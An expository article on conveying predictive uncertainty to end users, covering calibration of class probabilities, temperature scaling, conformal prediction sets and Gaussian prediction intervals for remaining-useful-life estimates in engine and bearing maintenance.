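# Communicating predictive uncertainty to end users: class probabilities and intervals in regression and remaining-useful-life prediction

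## What predictive uncertainty is, and two ways to state it

Predictive uncertainty is the doubt that remains about an outcome after a model has predicted it. Weather services, hospitals and factories use predictive models every day, and many of the people who act on the results are end users, such as planners, nurses or mechanics, with no special training in statistics or in the model. Given only a prediction, they have to guess how much to rely on it. Developers therefore often add a statement of uncertainty, usually either the probability that an event will happen or a range around a predicted number. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes explaining such statements to end users as still a significant challenge, partly because users differ in statistical literacy and partly because probabilities, variances and intervals are inherently hard to understand.

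Machine maintenance is a convenient example because engineers use both forms for the same equipment. Jamshidi, Kim and Arif (2025), in *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods*, divide the field into regression and classification. Regression means predicting a quantity, here usually remaining useful life (RUL), which Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, define as the time left before a system stops working as required. If an engine will fail at cycle F (a cycle is roughly one flight), its RUL at cycle t is F − t. Classification means predicting a category, such as "fails within 30 cycles" or "does not". A classifier typically gives each category a class probability between 0 and 1, which software often shows to users as the model's "confidence".

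### One engine, two statements

Suppose an airline runs a regression model and a classifier on the same engine. In March the regression model predicts 60 cycles left, with a 95 percent interval from 21 to 99. Some weeks later the classifier gives a 90 percent probability of failure within 30 cycles. Özcan (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in aircraft engine maintenance using the C-MAPSS dataset*, trained 13 models on simulated engine data from NASA to predict whether an engine would fail within 30 cycles. Özcan argued that a yes-or-no question about the near future suits maintenance teams better than an exact lifetime, because teams replace a part once its risk crosses some limit.

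Both statements summarize a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the outcome. For the engine, these are the probabilities that it fails after one more cycle, after two, and so on. The probabilities for the first 30 cycles add up to the probability of failure within 30 cycles. Cutting off the most extreme 2.5 percent of the probability at each end leaves a 95 percent interval.

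Anyone who has the distribution of remaining life can calculate the probability of failure within any window. If the March distribution is a bell curve, the chance of failure within 30 cycles is about 7 percent. If the classifier had given its 90 percent on the same day, the two models would have contradicted each other, and a mechanic who saw "60 cycles left" on one screen and "90 percent" on another could not easily have noticed. But the probability of failure within one window isn't enough to recover the distribution. A 90 percent chance of failure within 30 cycles is compatible with failure tomorrow or at the end of the window, and it doesn't show whether the other 10 percent of engines last 31 cycles or 300.

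The outcome for one engine can't show that either statement is wrong, because an engine still running after 30 cycles may be the one in ten that the statement allows for. Testing takes many cases. Class probabilities are tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the engines given a 90 percent probability of failing in the window, about nine in ten should fail in it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Özcan's most accurate model put 98.1 percent of cases in the right category, but a model can do that even if the outcomes it gives a 90 percent probability happen only six times in ten.

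For intervals, the corresponding test is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier write the requirement as P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where x is the sensor data, y is the true RUL, C(x) is the interval and α is the error rate the user will accept (0.05 for a 95 percent interval). This requirement applies to one outcome at a time. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that a firm with a separate 95 percent interval for each of the next twelve months faces a much greater than 5 percent chance that at least one month falls outside its interval. If the months were independent, that chance would be 46 percent. The same calculation applies to a group of engines that each have their own interval.

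A model can pass these tests and still be useless. A model that predicts the population's overall rate of a disease for every patient is perfectly calibrated, as Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) observe in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, but a doctor learns nothing from it about a particular patient. Intervals can be made similarly useless by having them cover every possible value. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) therefore pairs coverage with average length. Among intervals that contain the true value as often as they should, shorter ones are better. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier add that the length should vary with the difficulty of the case, so that users can tell easy predictions from hard ones.

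### Chance and lack of data

Predictive uncertainty combines two kinds of uncertainty, and both contribute to the width of "21 to 99". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the engine. Two engines with the same sensor readings today can fail at different times because readings are noisy, cracks grow irregularly and nobody knows what loads each engine will meet. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right relation between readings and lifetime, typically because the model has learned from too few engines, or from none like this one.

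As a general rule, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Data from more engines of the same kind won't reduce chance variation, but a new measurement might. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of adding features to the model's input. If an engineer fits a vibration sensor, for instance, some of the variation that seemed random may turn out to be caused by bearing wear.

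The other half also fails. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some uncertainty due to ignorance remains however much training data is added. In the example used for the proof, all the training data come from one setting, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. The prediction concerns a second setting, where a hidden fact with two equally likely values completely determines the outcome. More observations from the first setting carry no information about the hidden fact, but a single observation from the second reveals it. Young concludes that whether data can reduce uncertainty depends on where the data come from. An airline that has only flown in mild climates is in a similar position when it opens a desert route. A few records from the new route may improve the forecast considerably, while more records from the old routes may help little.

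Bhatt and colleagues write that most models account for noise but few express epistemic uncertainty. An interval shown to a user may therefore be narrow only because it leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Developers often address this by training several models, called an ensemble, and using their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues rank ensembles of neural networks among the best-performing methods. Young shows, however, that under some training conditions the disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. These findings are compatible, since a method can do well on the usual benchmarks and still fail on inputs the training data don't cover, where end users most need a warning.

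A single interval also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes mainly from chance or from lack of data, and the sensible response depends on which it is. The airline should keep a spare engine ready if the main source is chance, but an inspection or a few weeks of new records may be more useful if it is lack of data.

### Three kinds of interval

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of interval that look identical on a screen. A die shows the difference. Suppose that someone who doesn't know the die's long-run average rolls it 100 times and gets a mean of 3.5. A 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average then runs from about 3.2 to 3.8. After 10,000 rolls with the same mean it runs from about 3.47 to 3.53, and with more rolls it keeps shrinking. The prediction interval for the next roll is 1 to 6, and it stays 1 to 6 however long the rolling goes on. (Leaving out even one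 face would bring coverage down to 83 percent, so there is no narrower range that reaches 95.)

*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), which concerns forecasts of whether offenders will commit further violence, says that a sample four times as large may roughly halve the width of a confidence interval but leave a prediction interval virtually unchanged. This is because the confidence interval reflects only uncertainty about the average, which more data can reduce, while the prediction interval must also allow for variation in individual outcomes.

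The "95 percent" also means something different in each case. In a confidence interval it describes the procedure. If many people each rolled the die 100 times and worked out an interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average. The average is a fixed number, and any particular interval either contains it or doesn't. People who want to say that the average has a 95 percent probability of lying in this particular range need a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible averages, updates it with the rolls, and takes a range that holds 95 percent of the updated probability. The same approach applied to the next roll gives a prediction interval. Bhatt and colleagues think that Bayesian and non-Bayesian uncertainty convey similar information in practice, which is probably right for most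 end users, but an interval for the average and an interval for the next case convey different information.

A mechanic wants to know how long this particular engine will last, so "21 to 99" has to be a prediction interval. An interval for the average life of engines with these readings could be far narrower, and a mechanic who mistook it for a forecast for this engine would be much too confident.

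Writers use the names for these intervals inconsistently. Chatfield argued for "prediction interval" because "confidence interval" usually refers to fixed unknown quantities, and noted that some forecasting textbooks used "confidence interval" for both. Machine-learning writers often do the same. Bhatt and colleagues introduce uncertainty in regression as "error bars, also known as confidence intervals". In their example, a model predicts 943 ± 10 crimes in a city, where the ±10 is a 95 percent confidence interval equal to two standard deviations on each side. The model is predicting a count that the city will later observe, so in Chatfield's usage this is a prediction interval.

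The interval would also be remarkably narrow for a prediction interval. If crimes happened independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would give the count a standard deviation of about 31 (the square root of 943), so a 95 percent prediction interval would have to extend about 60 on each side. A margin of ten is therefore hard to believe for the next count, though it is plausible for the average. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how readers can form different beliefs about the same city depending on whether they take the label literally or loosely.

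The documentation for a MATLAB function that estimates RUL also calls the accompanying range a confidence interval. Jamshidi and colleagues likewise write of "calibrated confidence intervals for each prediction". The confusion goes beyond vocabulary. Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

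### One outcome with a probability, or a set of outcomes

In ordinary speech, people also express uncertainty about a quantity or an event in two ways. In what psychologists call the probabilistic approach, the speaker picks one outcome and says how probable it is, in numbers or in words, as in "it will probably fail this month". In the range approach, the speaker names a set of outcomes without giving a probability, as in "it has somewhere between 20 and 100 cycles left". The classifier's output is an example of the probabilistic approach. A 95 percent interval combines the two by giving a probability for a whole set of outcomes.

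An interval has to include both a range and a percentage, which are more informative together than either is alone. If the March distribution for the engine is a bell curve, then "47 to 73 cycles" is a correct 50 percent interval, "21 to 99" a correct 95 percent interval and "9 to 111" a correct 99 percent interval. All three express the same state of knowledge. A user who sees only the range can't tell a precise forecast from a vague one stated at a low percentage, and a narrower range at a lower percentage may seem to reflect better knowledge when it is only less likely to contain the true value.

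Bhatt and colleagues describe a case where the choice of interval could decide whether people use a system. A model predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer and shows 95 percent intervals. The intervals are so wide that many healthy patients fall within the error bars for early-stage cancer. The tool seems imprecise to the doctors, so they override it every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the distribution, might have worked better. It might, but the true value falls outside that range half the time, and a doctor who didn't know this would be worse off than before.

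The example belongs to a larger argument that uncertainty is a form of transparency. Research on transparency had mostly focused on explaining a model's output, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that a user can understand the reasons for an output and still not know whether the model has enough knowledge for the case at hand. Uncertainty estimates provide that information, and Bhatt and colleagues expect them to improve fairness, decisions and trust. They can improve fairness because high epistemic uncertainty for one group can reveal that the training data under-represent it. By trust, Bhatt and colleagues mean appropriate trust, which will sometimes be less than users had before.

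The benefit for decisions is the easiest to state exactly. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as Bhatt and colleagues assume, the doctor should act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. A model that outputs only the likelier category would give "no cancer" whether the probability was 0.1 percent or 30 percent, though the doctor should act only in the second case. All this depends on calibration. Without it, Bhatt and colleagues say, the estimates give users false information and the model isn't transparent at all.

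The usefulness of a stated uncertainty depends as much on how users interpret the numbers as on the model, and no property of the model can guarantee that they interpret them correctly. Four kinds of evidence are relevant. The first is theory, which can establish what a probability or an interval guarantees under stated assumptions, but not whether a given fleet of engines meets them. The second is tests on data, which can check that. Researchers take machines whose failure times they know and count how often the model's statements came true. Good test results still don't show whether users understand those statements.

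In experiments with people, researchers show different formats to randomly assigned groups and compare what each group believes or decides. This lets them attribute a difference to the format, though the participants are often volunteers with little at stake. Bhatt and colleagues noted in 2021 that such work had mostly dealt with discrete outcomes, and that researchers poorly understood how people perceive uncertainty about continuous ones. That gap applies to RUL intervals, since RUL is continuous. They also advised treating laboratory findings as hypotheses to test with real users in their normal work, partly because of a field study in which clinicians rejected a decision tool that had done well in the laboratory. The clinicians saw little need for the tool, didn't trust its output and found it awkward to use where they worked. Field studies and interviews can uncover such obstacles, but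 they usually involve few people and no comparison group, so they are much weaker evidence on whether stating the uncertainty differently would have changed anything.

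## Class probability as a statement of confidence

A classifier reaches its class probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, and a formula then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In neural networks the usual formula is the softmax. If z_1 to z_K are the scores for K classes, the probability of class k is

exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)].

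Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence.

Suppose a classifier uses vibration readings to sort pump bearings into three classes: inner-ring fault, outer-ring fault and healthy. For one bearing, the scores are 5, 2.5 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 163.3. Dividing each by the total gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the mechanic sees "inner-ring fault, 91 percent".

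Only the differences between the scores affect the result. Scores of −5, −7.5 and −9 would also give 91 percent, even if such low scores meant that the readings matched none of the classes well. The formula turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the output always looks like a set of probabilities, whether or not it matches how often the faults occur. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which concerns space launchers, treats the output of most classifiers as a score for ranking cases, and as a probability only after calibration.

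### Measuring calibration

Applied to the top class, calibration means that nine in ten of the diagnoses given a confidence of 0.9 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Few diagnoses have exactly the same confidence, so testers put similar ones in a group and compare the group's average confidence with the share that turned out right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

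ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in group m and n is the total. Here is an invented example with 200 diagnoses.

| Confidence range | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

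The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. The classifier is overconfident in every group, especially where its confidence is highest. A mechanic who trusted the confidence in the bottom row would expect 5 wrong diagnoses in 100, but 20 would be wrong.

A low ECE can hide errors in the probabilities. If they are too high for one type of fault and too low for another, the errors can cancel within a group. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, add that the result depends on how ECE is measured, which makes comparisons between studies unreliable. This version of ECE also checks only the largest probability, so the 7 percent for an outer-ring fault could be badly wrong without affecting it. That would matter if the outer-ring fault were the more dangerous one.

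ECE also can't detect a calibrated but useless model that gives every case the overall frequency of the class as its probability. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on yes-or-no problems, and such a model had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE. Because ECE misses this problem, Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, which also penalizes uninformative predictions.

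### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. The developer chooses T on held-out cases to make the corrected probabilities fit the true classes as well as possible. If T is 2, the scores for the bearing become 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

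Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the diagnosis is still an inner-ring fault, and temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. But the mechanic now sees 70 percent instead of 91, and the estimated chance that the bearing is healthy has risen from 2 percent to 10, which may be enough to justify a second look before taking the pump apart. (For models that are too cautious, a T below 1 raises confidence.) *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses the method in factories because poor calibration can lead maintenance staff to act on confident but wrong diagnoses, or to take correct ones too lightly. Because temperature scaling adjusts only one number, it can correct a general tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence but can't identify which diagnoses are wrong.

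### Are modern classifiers overconfident?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks for classifying images and text typically had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 10 percent. The highest was 16.5 percent, for a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3 percent. They suggested that once a large network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, further training can still improve its training objective by making it more confident.

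In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image models on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found that the three most recent designs were underconfident rather than overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate model. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

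These results didn't carry over well to four sets of medical images, where ConvNeXt was among the better-calibrated models from the start. The correction also failed on badly distorted photographs. For one recent model, EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of distortion, probably because the developers had set T on clear photographs, where the model needed more confidence. Distortion lowered the model's accuracy, so the added confidence likely made its calibration worse.

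The largest comparison so far, by Berta and colleagues, covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. They ranked dozens of correction methods by Brier score and included the uncorrected model in the ranking. For image models, the uncorrected output beat fewer than 20 percent of the corrections, so correcting usually helped. For older kinds of model on yes-or-no problems with tabular data, it beat about half, and no method gave a consistent improvement. Temperature scaling is no longer the best choice. On image problems with several classes, structured matrix scaling, a more flexible method, beat about 95 percent of the alternatives.

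Correcting a classifier's probabilities can even make them worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling, an older method related to temperature scaling, with two adjustable numbers, improved one standard score in only 49.8 percent of trials. Strong models such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, tended to get worse. This may be partly because the cases set aside for the correction can't be used to train the model. Maintenance data often come as tables of sensor readings, so a developer in that field shouldn't assume that a classifier is overconfident, or that a standard correction will help, without measuring calibration on the machines in question.

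### Unfamiliar cases and ambiguous classes

A classifier that is well calibrated on past data may be poorly calibrated under new conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, trained classifiers on data from an electric motor at loads of up to 30 newton-metres. In a test with a voltage fault at 15 newton-metres, their baseline classifier made no errors and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.000. At 40 newton-metres, it was right 37 percent of the time and its ECE was 0.545. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 92 percent.

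The voltage fault gave the worst result of the three faults tested. With an off-centre rotor, the same classifier was still 84 percent accurate at the higher load. Continually adjusting the model to incoming data raised accuracy on the voltage fault to 72 percent, with an ECE of 0.228. This is much better, but still too poor for a user to take the classifier's probabilities literally.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that a very common type of neural network gives arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from its training data. As an input becomes more extreme, the scores all grow by roughly the same factor. This widens the gaps between them, and the softmax turns wider gaps into higher confidence. If the bearing's scores grew from 5, 2.5 and 1 to 20, 10 and 4, the network's confidence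 would rise from 91 to 99.995 percent.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such examples can mislead, because magnifying an input is easy in a simple diagram but has no obvious counterpart in a task like recognizing handwritten digits. The objection is fair for images but seems weaker for machine data, since a faulty amplifier could magnify a vibration signal.

A related problem is that an ordinary classifier has to assign a new kind of fault to one of the classes it was trained on. That class may be "healthy", as Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*. They removed one of six bearing conditions at a time from the training data, then tested whether models that make several predictions per case could flag samples of the missing condition as untrustworthy. Ensembles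 flagged 94 to 98 percent of these samples, while two other methods flagged about 70 percent. The ensembles also flagged 10 to 15 percent of the familiar samples. A higher threshold reduced these false alarms to 2 to 3 percent, but Jalayer and colleagues had tuned it on examples of the removed condition, which a real plant wouldn't have.

Even for familiar cases, a class probability doesn't show how much data supports it. Suppose 9 of 10 past pumps with one set of readings failed, and 9,000 of 10,000 with another set failed. A classifier could reasonably give 0.9 in both cases. But the small sample is compatible with a true failure rate from about 60 to 98 percent, and the large one only with a rate very close to 90. This difference may not affect an immediate decision with fixed costs, but it matters when someone is deciding whether to collect more evidence, because one more surviving pump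 would lower the first estimate to 82 percent and leave the second at about 90.

The classifier leaves out epistemic uncertainty. It treats its probabilities as exact, as *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) observes. Ordinary training can't fix this, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), because the data contain outcomes but not their true probabilities.

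The meaning of the percentage also depends on how people defined the classes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes ambiguous labels as a neglected source of calibration error. For example, six in ten inspectors might call a slightly pitted bearing "faulty" and the rest "healthy". If the training labels record only the majority opinion, a classifier that gives such bearings a 99 percent probability of being faulty can be well calibrated against those labels. But a mechanic would be wrong to read the 99 percent as near-unanimity among experts.

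### The alternatives behind the top class

Showing only the largest probability also hides the competing diagnoses. Suppose one classifier gives 0.51 to an inner-ring fault and 0.49 to an outer-ring fault. Another gives 0.51 to an inner-ring fault and spreads the remaining 0.49 evenly over nine other faults, at about 0.05 each. Both would display "51 percent", and both diagnoses are equally likely to be wrong.

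The mechanic's best response, however, depends on the number of candidate faults. With two candidates, one test that rules out the outer ring confirms an inner-ring fault, or the mechanic can bring both parts. With ten candidates, ruling out one of the nine alternatives raises the probability of an inner-ring fault only from 51 to 54 percent, and bringing parts for every possibility may be impractical.

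Entropy is a standard measure of how widely probability is spread. It is the sum of −p log p over all classes, which with base-2 logarithms is 1.0 bits for the first classifier and 2.6 bits for the second. Bhatt and colleagues note that entropy separates the amount of uncertainty from the prediction itself. Entropy can help a system decide when to call in an expert, but a mechanic would probably learn more from seeing the main alternatives by name.

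### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the true class at a stated rate, such as 90 percent. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which also produces intervals for numeric predictions. The method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) starts with held-out cases whose true class is known. For each case, the developer computes 1 minus the probability the model gave the true class, so a higher result means a worse prediction.

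With 99 held-out cases and a 90 percent target, the developer sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the bearing, with its corrected probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set would be "inner-ring fault or outer-ring fault".

The method reaches its target even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. A poor model produces larger prediction sets. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) found that the sets also grew as the target became stricter, and recommended using their size as a direct sign of uncertainty.

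*CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to railways. A track circuit locates trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails. If the circuit fails, the system treats the track as occupied and traffic stops. The researchers, all from the manufacturer Alstom, trained a neural network to recognize ten types of failure from early changes in the signal, when the types still look much alike. In one example, the network identified the coming failure less than 1 percent of the way from the first anomaly to breakdown, compared with 59 percent for a conventional method.

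The network was right about 99.3 percent of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues added prediction sets with a 99 percent target and report sufficient coverage for all ten types. The sets contained 1.06 classes on average, so if each contained one or two, about 6 in 100 contained two. This is useful to maintenance staff, who would nearly always get a single diagnosis and otherwise a short list to check.

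It is doubtful that the 99 percent would hold on a working railway. The team produced the failures in a laboratory, recorded each type once, and cut each recording into thousands of overlapping segments. The training, calibration and test segments for each failure must therefore have come from the same recording, so the test gives little evidence of performance on a different track circuit with the same fault.

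Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that an empty set, where no class is probable enough to include, can reveal an unknown fault, but they report no test of this. It would work only if the network gave every class a low probability when a signal was unfamiliar, and networks often don't.

The target is also an average over all cases. If nine in ten cases are easy, and the sets contain the true class for all of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, coverage is 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) identifies confident mistakes by the classifier as the cases where sets are most likely to miss the true class. So a set with one class and a 99 percent target doesn't mean that this particular diagnosis has a 99 percent chance of being right.

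### Turning remaining life into a class

Bearing fault classes correspond to different physical conditions, but "fails within 30 cycles" is defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, remaining life. Engines with 29 and 31 cycles left are in almost the same condition but fall into different classes, while engines with 31 and 300 cycles left fall into the same class.

The cutoff affects what the model learns. If a classifier gives a 90 percent probability of failure within the window to an engine that has 31 cycles left, training penalizes it as much as if the engine had 300 left, although the first prediction was nearly right. Accuracy scores also treat missing an engine that fails on the next cycle the same as missing one that fails on the 29th. Özcan's 98.1 percent accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the errors were harmless near-misses at the boundary or missed engines that were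 about to fail.

The boundary can also affect users. If the software displays only the more likely class, a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the prediction from "does not fail" to "fails", even though the engine has barely changed. Showing the probability avoids this sudden change, but an airline that wants to plan 50 cycles ahead still needs a new classifier.

Developers can recover some of the detail by using more classes, such as 0 to 10 cycles, 11 to 30, 31 to 100 and over 100. But the standard training method for a softmax classifier does not account for the order of the classes. When an engine has 8 cycles left, the penalty is the same whether the model puts 60 percent on "11 to 30" or on "over 100", provided the correct class gets the same probability.

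How much the loss matters depends on the decision. If a workshop's only choice is whether to replace a part at the next service, 30 cycles away, a calibrated probability of failure before then is close to what it needs. The probability is less useful for deciding which of several engines to service first, because two engines with the same probability may have very different amounts of life left.

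## How a 95 percent interval is built from a bell curve

A regression model can avoid a fixed 30-cycle cutoff by predicting a whole distribution of remaining life. To keep this manageable, developers often assume that the distribution is Gaussian, the symmetric bell curve also known as the normal distribution. Two numbers then describe it completely. The mean, μ, sets the position of the peak, and the standard deviation, σ, sets the width. The height of the curve at a remaining life of y cycles is

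[1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The model outputs a μ and a σ for each engine, and the software turns them into a range:

95 percent interval = μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ.

For the engine in March, μ is 60 cycles and σ is 20, so the interval runs from 20.8 to 99.2, or "21 to 99" when rounded for display.

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the shape of the curve, and other percentages need other multipliers. Subtracting the mean from any Gaussian quantity and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one table works for every Gaussian quantity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's table, *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, lists the area under this curve between 0 and any chosen point. The area between 0 and 1.96 is 0.475, and by symmetry the area between −1.96 and 0 is the same,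 so the total is 0.95.

| Probability inside the interval | Multiplier of σ | Interval for the March engine (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.67 | 46.5 to 73.5 |
| 80 percent | 1.28 | 34.4 to 85.6 |
| 90 percent | 1.645 | 27.1 to 92.9 |
| 95 percent | 1.96 | 20.8 to 99.2 |

Many developers round 1.96 up to 2, which raises the probability only to 95.4 percent. Leaving error bars unlabeled matters much more. Bhatt and colleagues note that error bars commonly show either the standard deviation or some percentiles. The true life falls outside a range of one standard deviation on each side about one time in three, compared with one time in 20 for a 95 percent interval.

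### Where the standard deviation comes from

The simplest choice for σ is the standard deviation of the model's past errors, but this gives every engine an equally wide interval. A neural network can instead learn a separate σ for each case. Srinivasan, Andresen and Holst (2023), in *Ensemble Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction*, did this with NASA's simulated jet engines. Each of their networks outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both to make the following penalty as small as possible:

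log(σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where y is the true remaining life. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the bell curve's height at y. Training therefore looks for the curves that make the observed lifetimes most probable, which statisticians call maximizing the Gaussian likelihood.

The penalty is lowest when σ is realistic, so the network can learn σ even though the training data contain no correct values for it. If a prediction misses by 20 cycles, the penalty is 4.3 for a σ of 10, 3.5 for a σ of 20 and 3.8 for a σ of 40. Too small a σ magnifies the squared error and too large a σ raises the logarithm, so the best value equals the size of the miss. Over many engines with similar readings, the best σ is the typical size of their errors.

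A σ learned this way represents only aleatoric uncertainty. Developers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a Gaussian process.

In an ensemble, the spread of the networks' predicted means measures their disagreement. Srinivasan and colleagues used 15 networks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. At prediction time, the software runs the network many times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. The spread of the results takes the place of disagreement between networks. Biggio, Wieland and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors*, gave their dropout network an extra output for noise, because the basic method assumes the same amount of noise for every input.

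A Gaussian process treats the relation between readings and lifetime as an unknown function and assumes that similar readings go with similar lifetimes. Uncertainty about the function is small near the training cases and grows with distance from them. The variance of the prediction is the variance of the function plus the variance of the noise. The exact calculation becomes very slow on large datasets because doubling the number of cases requires about eight times as much computation. Biggio and colleagues had roughly half a million training samples, so they used approximations that summarize the data with a few hundred representative points.

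### Adding the two parts together

Variances add, but standard deviations don't. For an ensemble of M networks with means μ_1 to μ_M and standard deviations σ_1 to σ_M, the combined mean μ is the average of the means, and

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_i² + (1/M) Σ (μ_i − μ)².

The total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. Suppose two networks assess the March engine. One predicts 48 cycles and the other 72, each with a standard deviation of 16. The average predicted variance is 16², or 256. Each mean is 12 cycles from their average of 60, so the variance of the means is 12², or 144. The total variance is 400, so the engine's σ is √400, or 20 cycles.

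Software that used only one part would show a narrower interval and a lower risk of early failure.

| Uncertainty included | σ | 95 percent interval | Chance of failure within 30 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance only | 16 | 28.6 to 91.4 | 3.0 percent |
| Disagreement only | 12 | 36.5 to 83.5 | 0.6 percent |
| Both | 20 | 20.8 to 99.2 | 6.7 percent |

Leaving out the disagreement makes the interval only a fifth narrower, which a user might not notice, but it cuts the stated risk of early failure by more than half, because the probability of an extreme outcome is far more sensitive to σ than the interval's width is.

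Srinivasan and colleagues trained their ensemble on engines that ran under one operating condition, then applied it to engines that ran under six. The epistemic part of the uncertainty rose sharply, but the aleatoric part stayed about the same because the networks had learned it from the original engines. An interval based only on the learned σ would not have warned users that the new engines were unfamiliar.

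*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) used only the learned part. On the simplest of four NASA datasets, σ averaged 8.4 cycles, while the typical error (root mean square) was 16.2 cycles even in the best run. If σ were the same for every engine and the errors followed a bell curve, a 95 percent interval would contain the true remaining life only about 69 percent of the time. Sharma reports coverage of at least 93.5 percent on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, even though σ varied between engines.

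Including both parts still leaves out some uncertainty, because networks trained on the same data can share the same errors. Chatfield warned that the most common way of calculating intervals assumes the best-fitting model is correct. He added that intervals tend to be too narrow because models often forecast new cases less accurately than the cases they were fitted to.

### What a symmetric interval implies

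A mechanic reads "60 cycles left, 95 percent interval 21 to 99." If the interval was built from a bell curve, it implies that 1 in 40 engines like this one will fail within 21 cycles and 1 in 40 will last more than 99. It also implies that a failure 30 cycles earlier than predicted is as likely as one 30 cycles later, that the most likely remaining life is 60 cycles, and that half of these engines will last longer than that.

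Values near the middle of the range are also much more likely than values near its ends. The middle half, from about 40 to 80 cycles, holds 67 percent of the probability (68 percent if the software uses 2 instead of 1.96), and each outer quarter holds only 14 percent. Someone who assumed every value in the range was equally likely would put the chance of failure within 30 cycles at about 14 percent, twice the figure from the bell curve.

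The engine's sensor readings affect only μ and σ. Everything else in these claims comes from the developer's choice of a bell curve, and the claims can be false if remaining life follows some other distribution.

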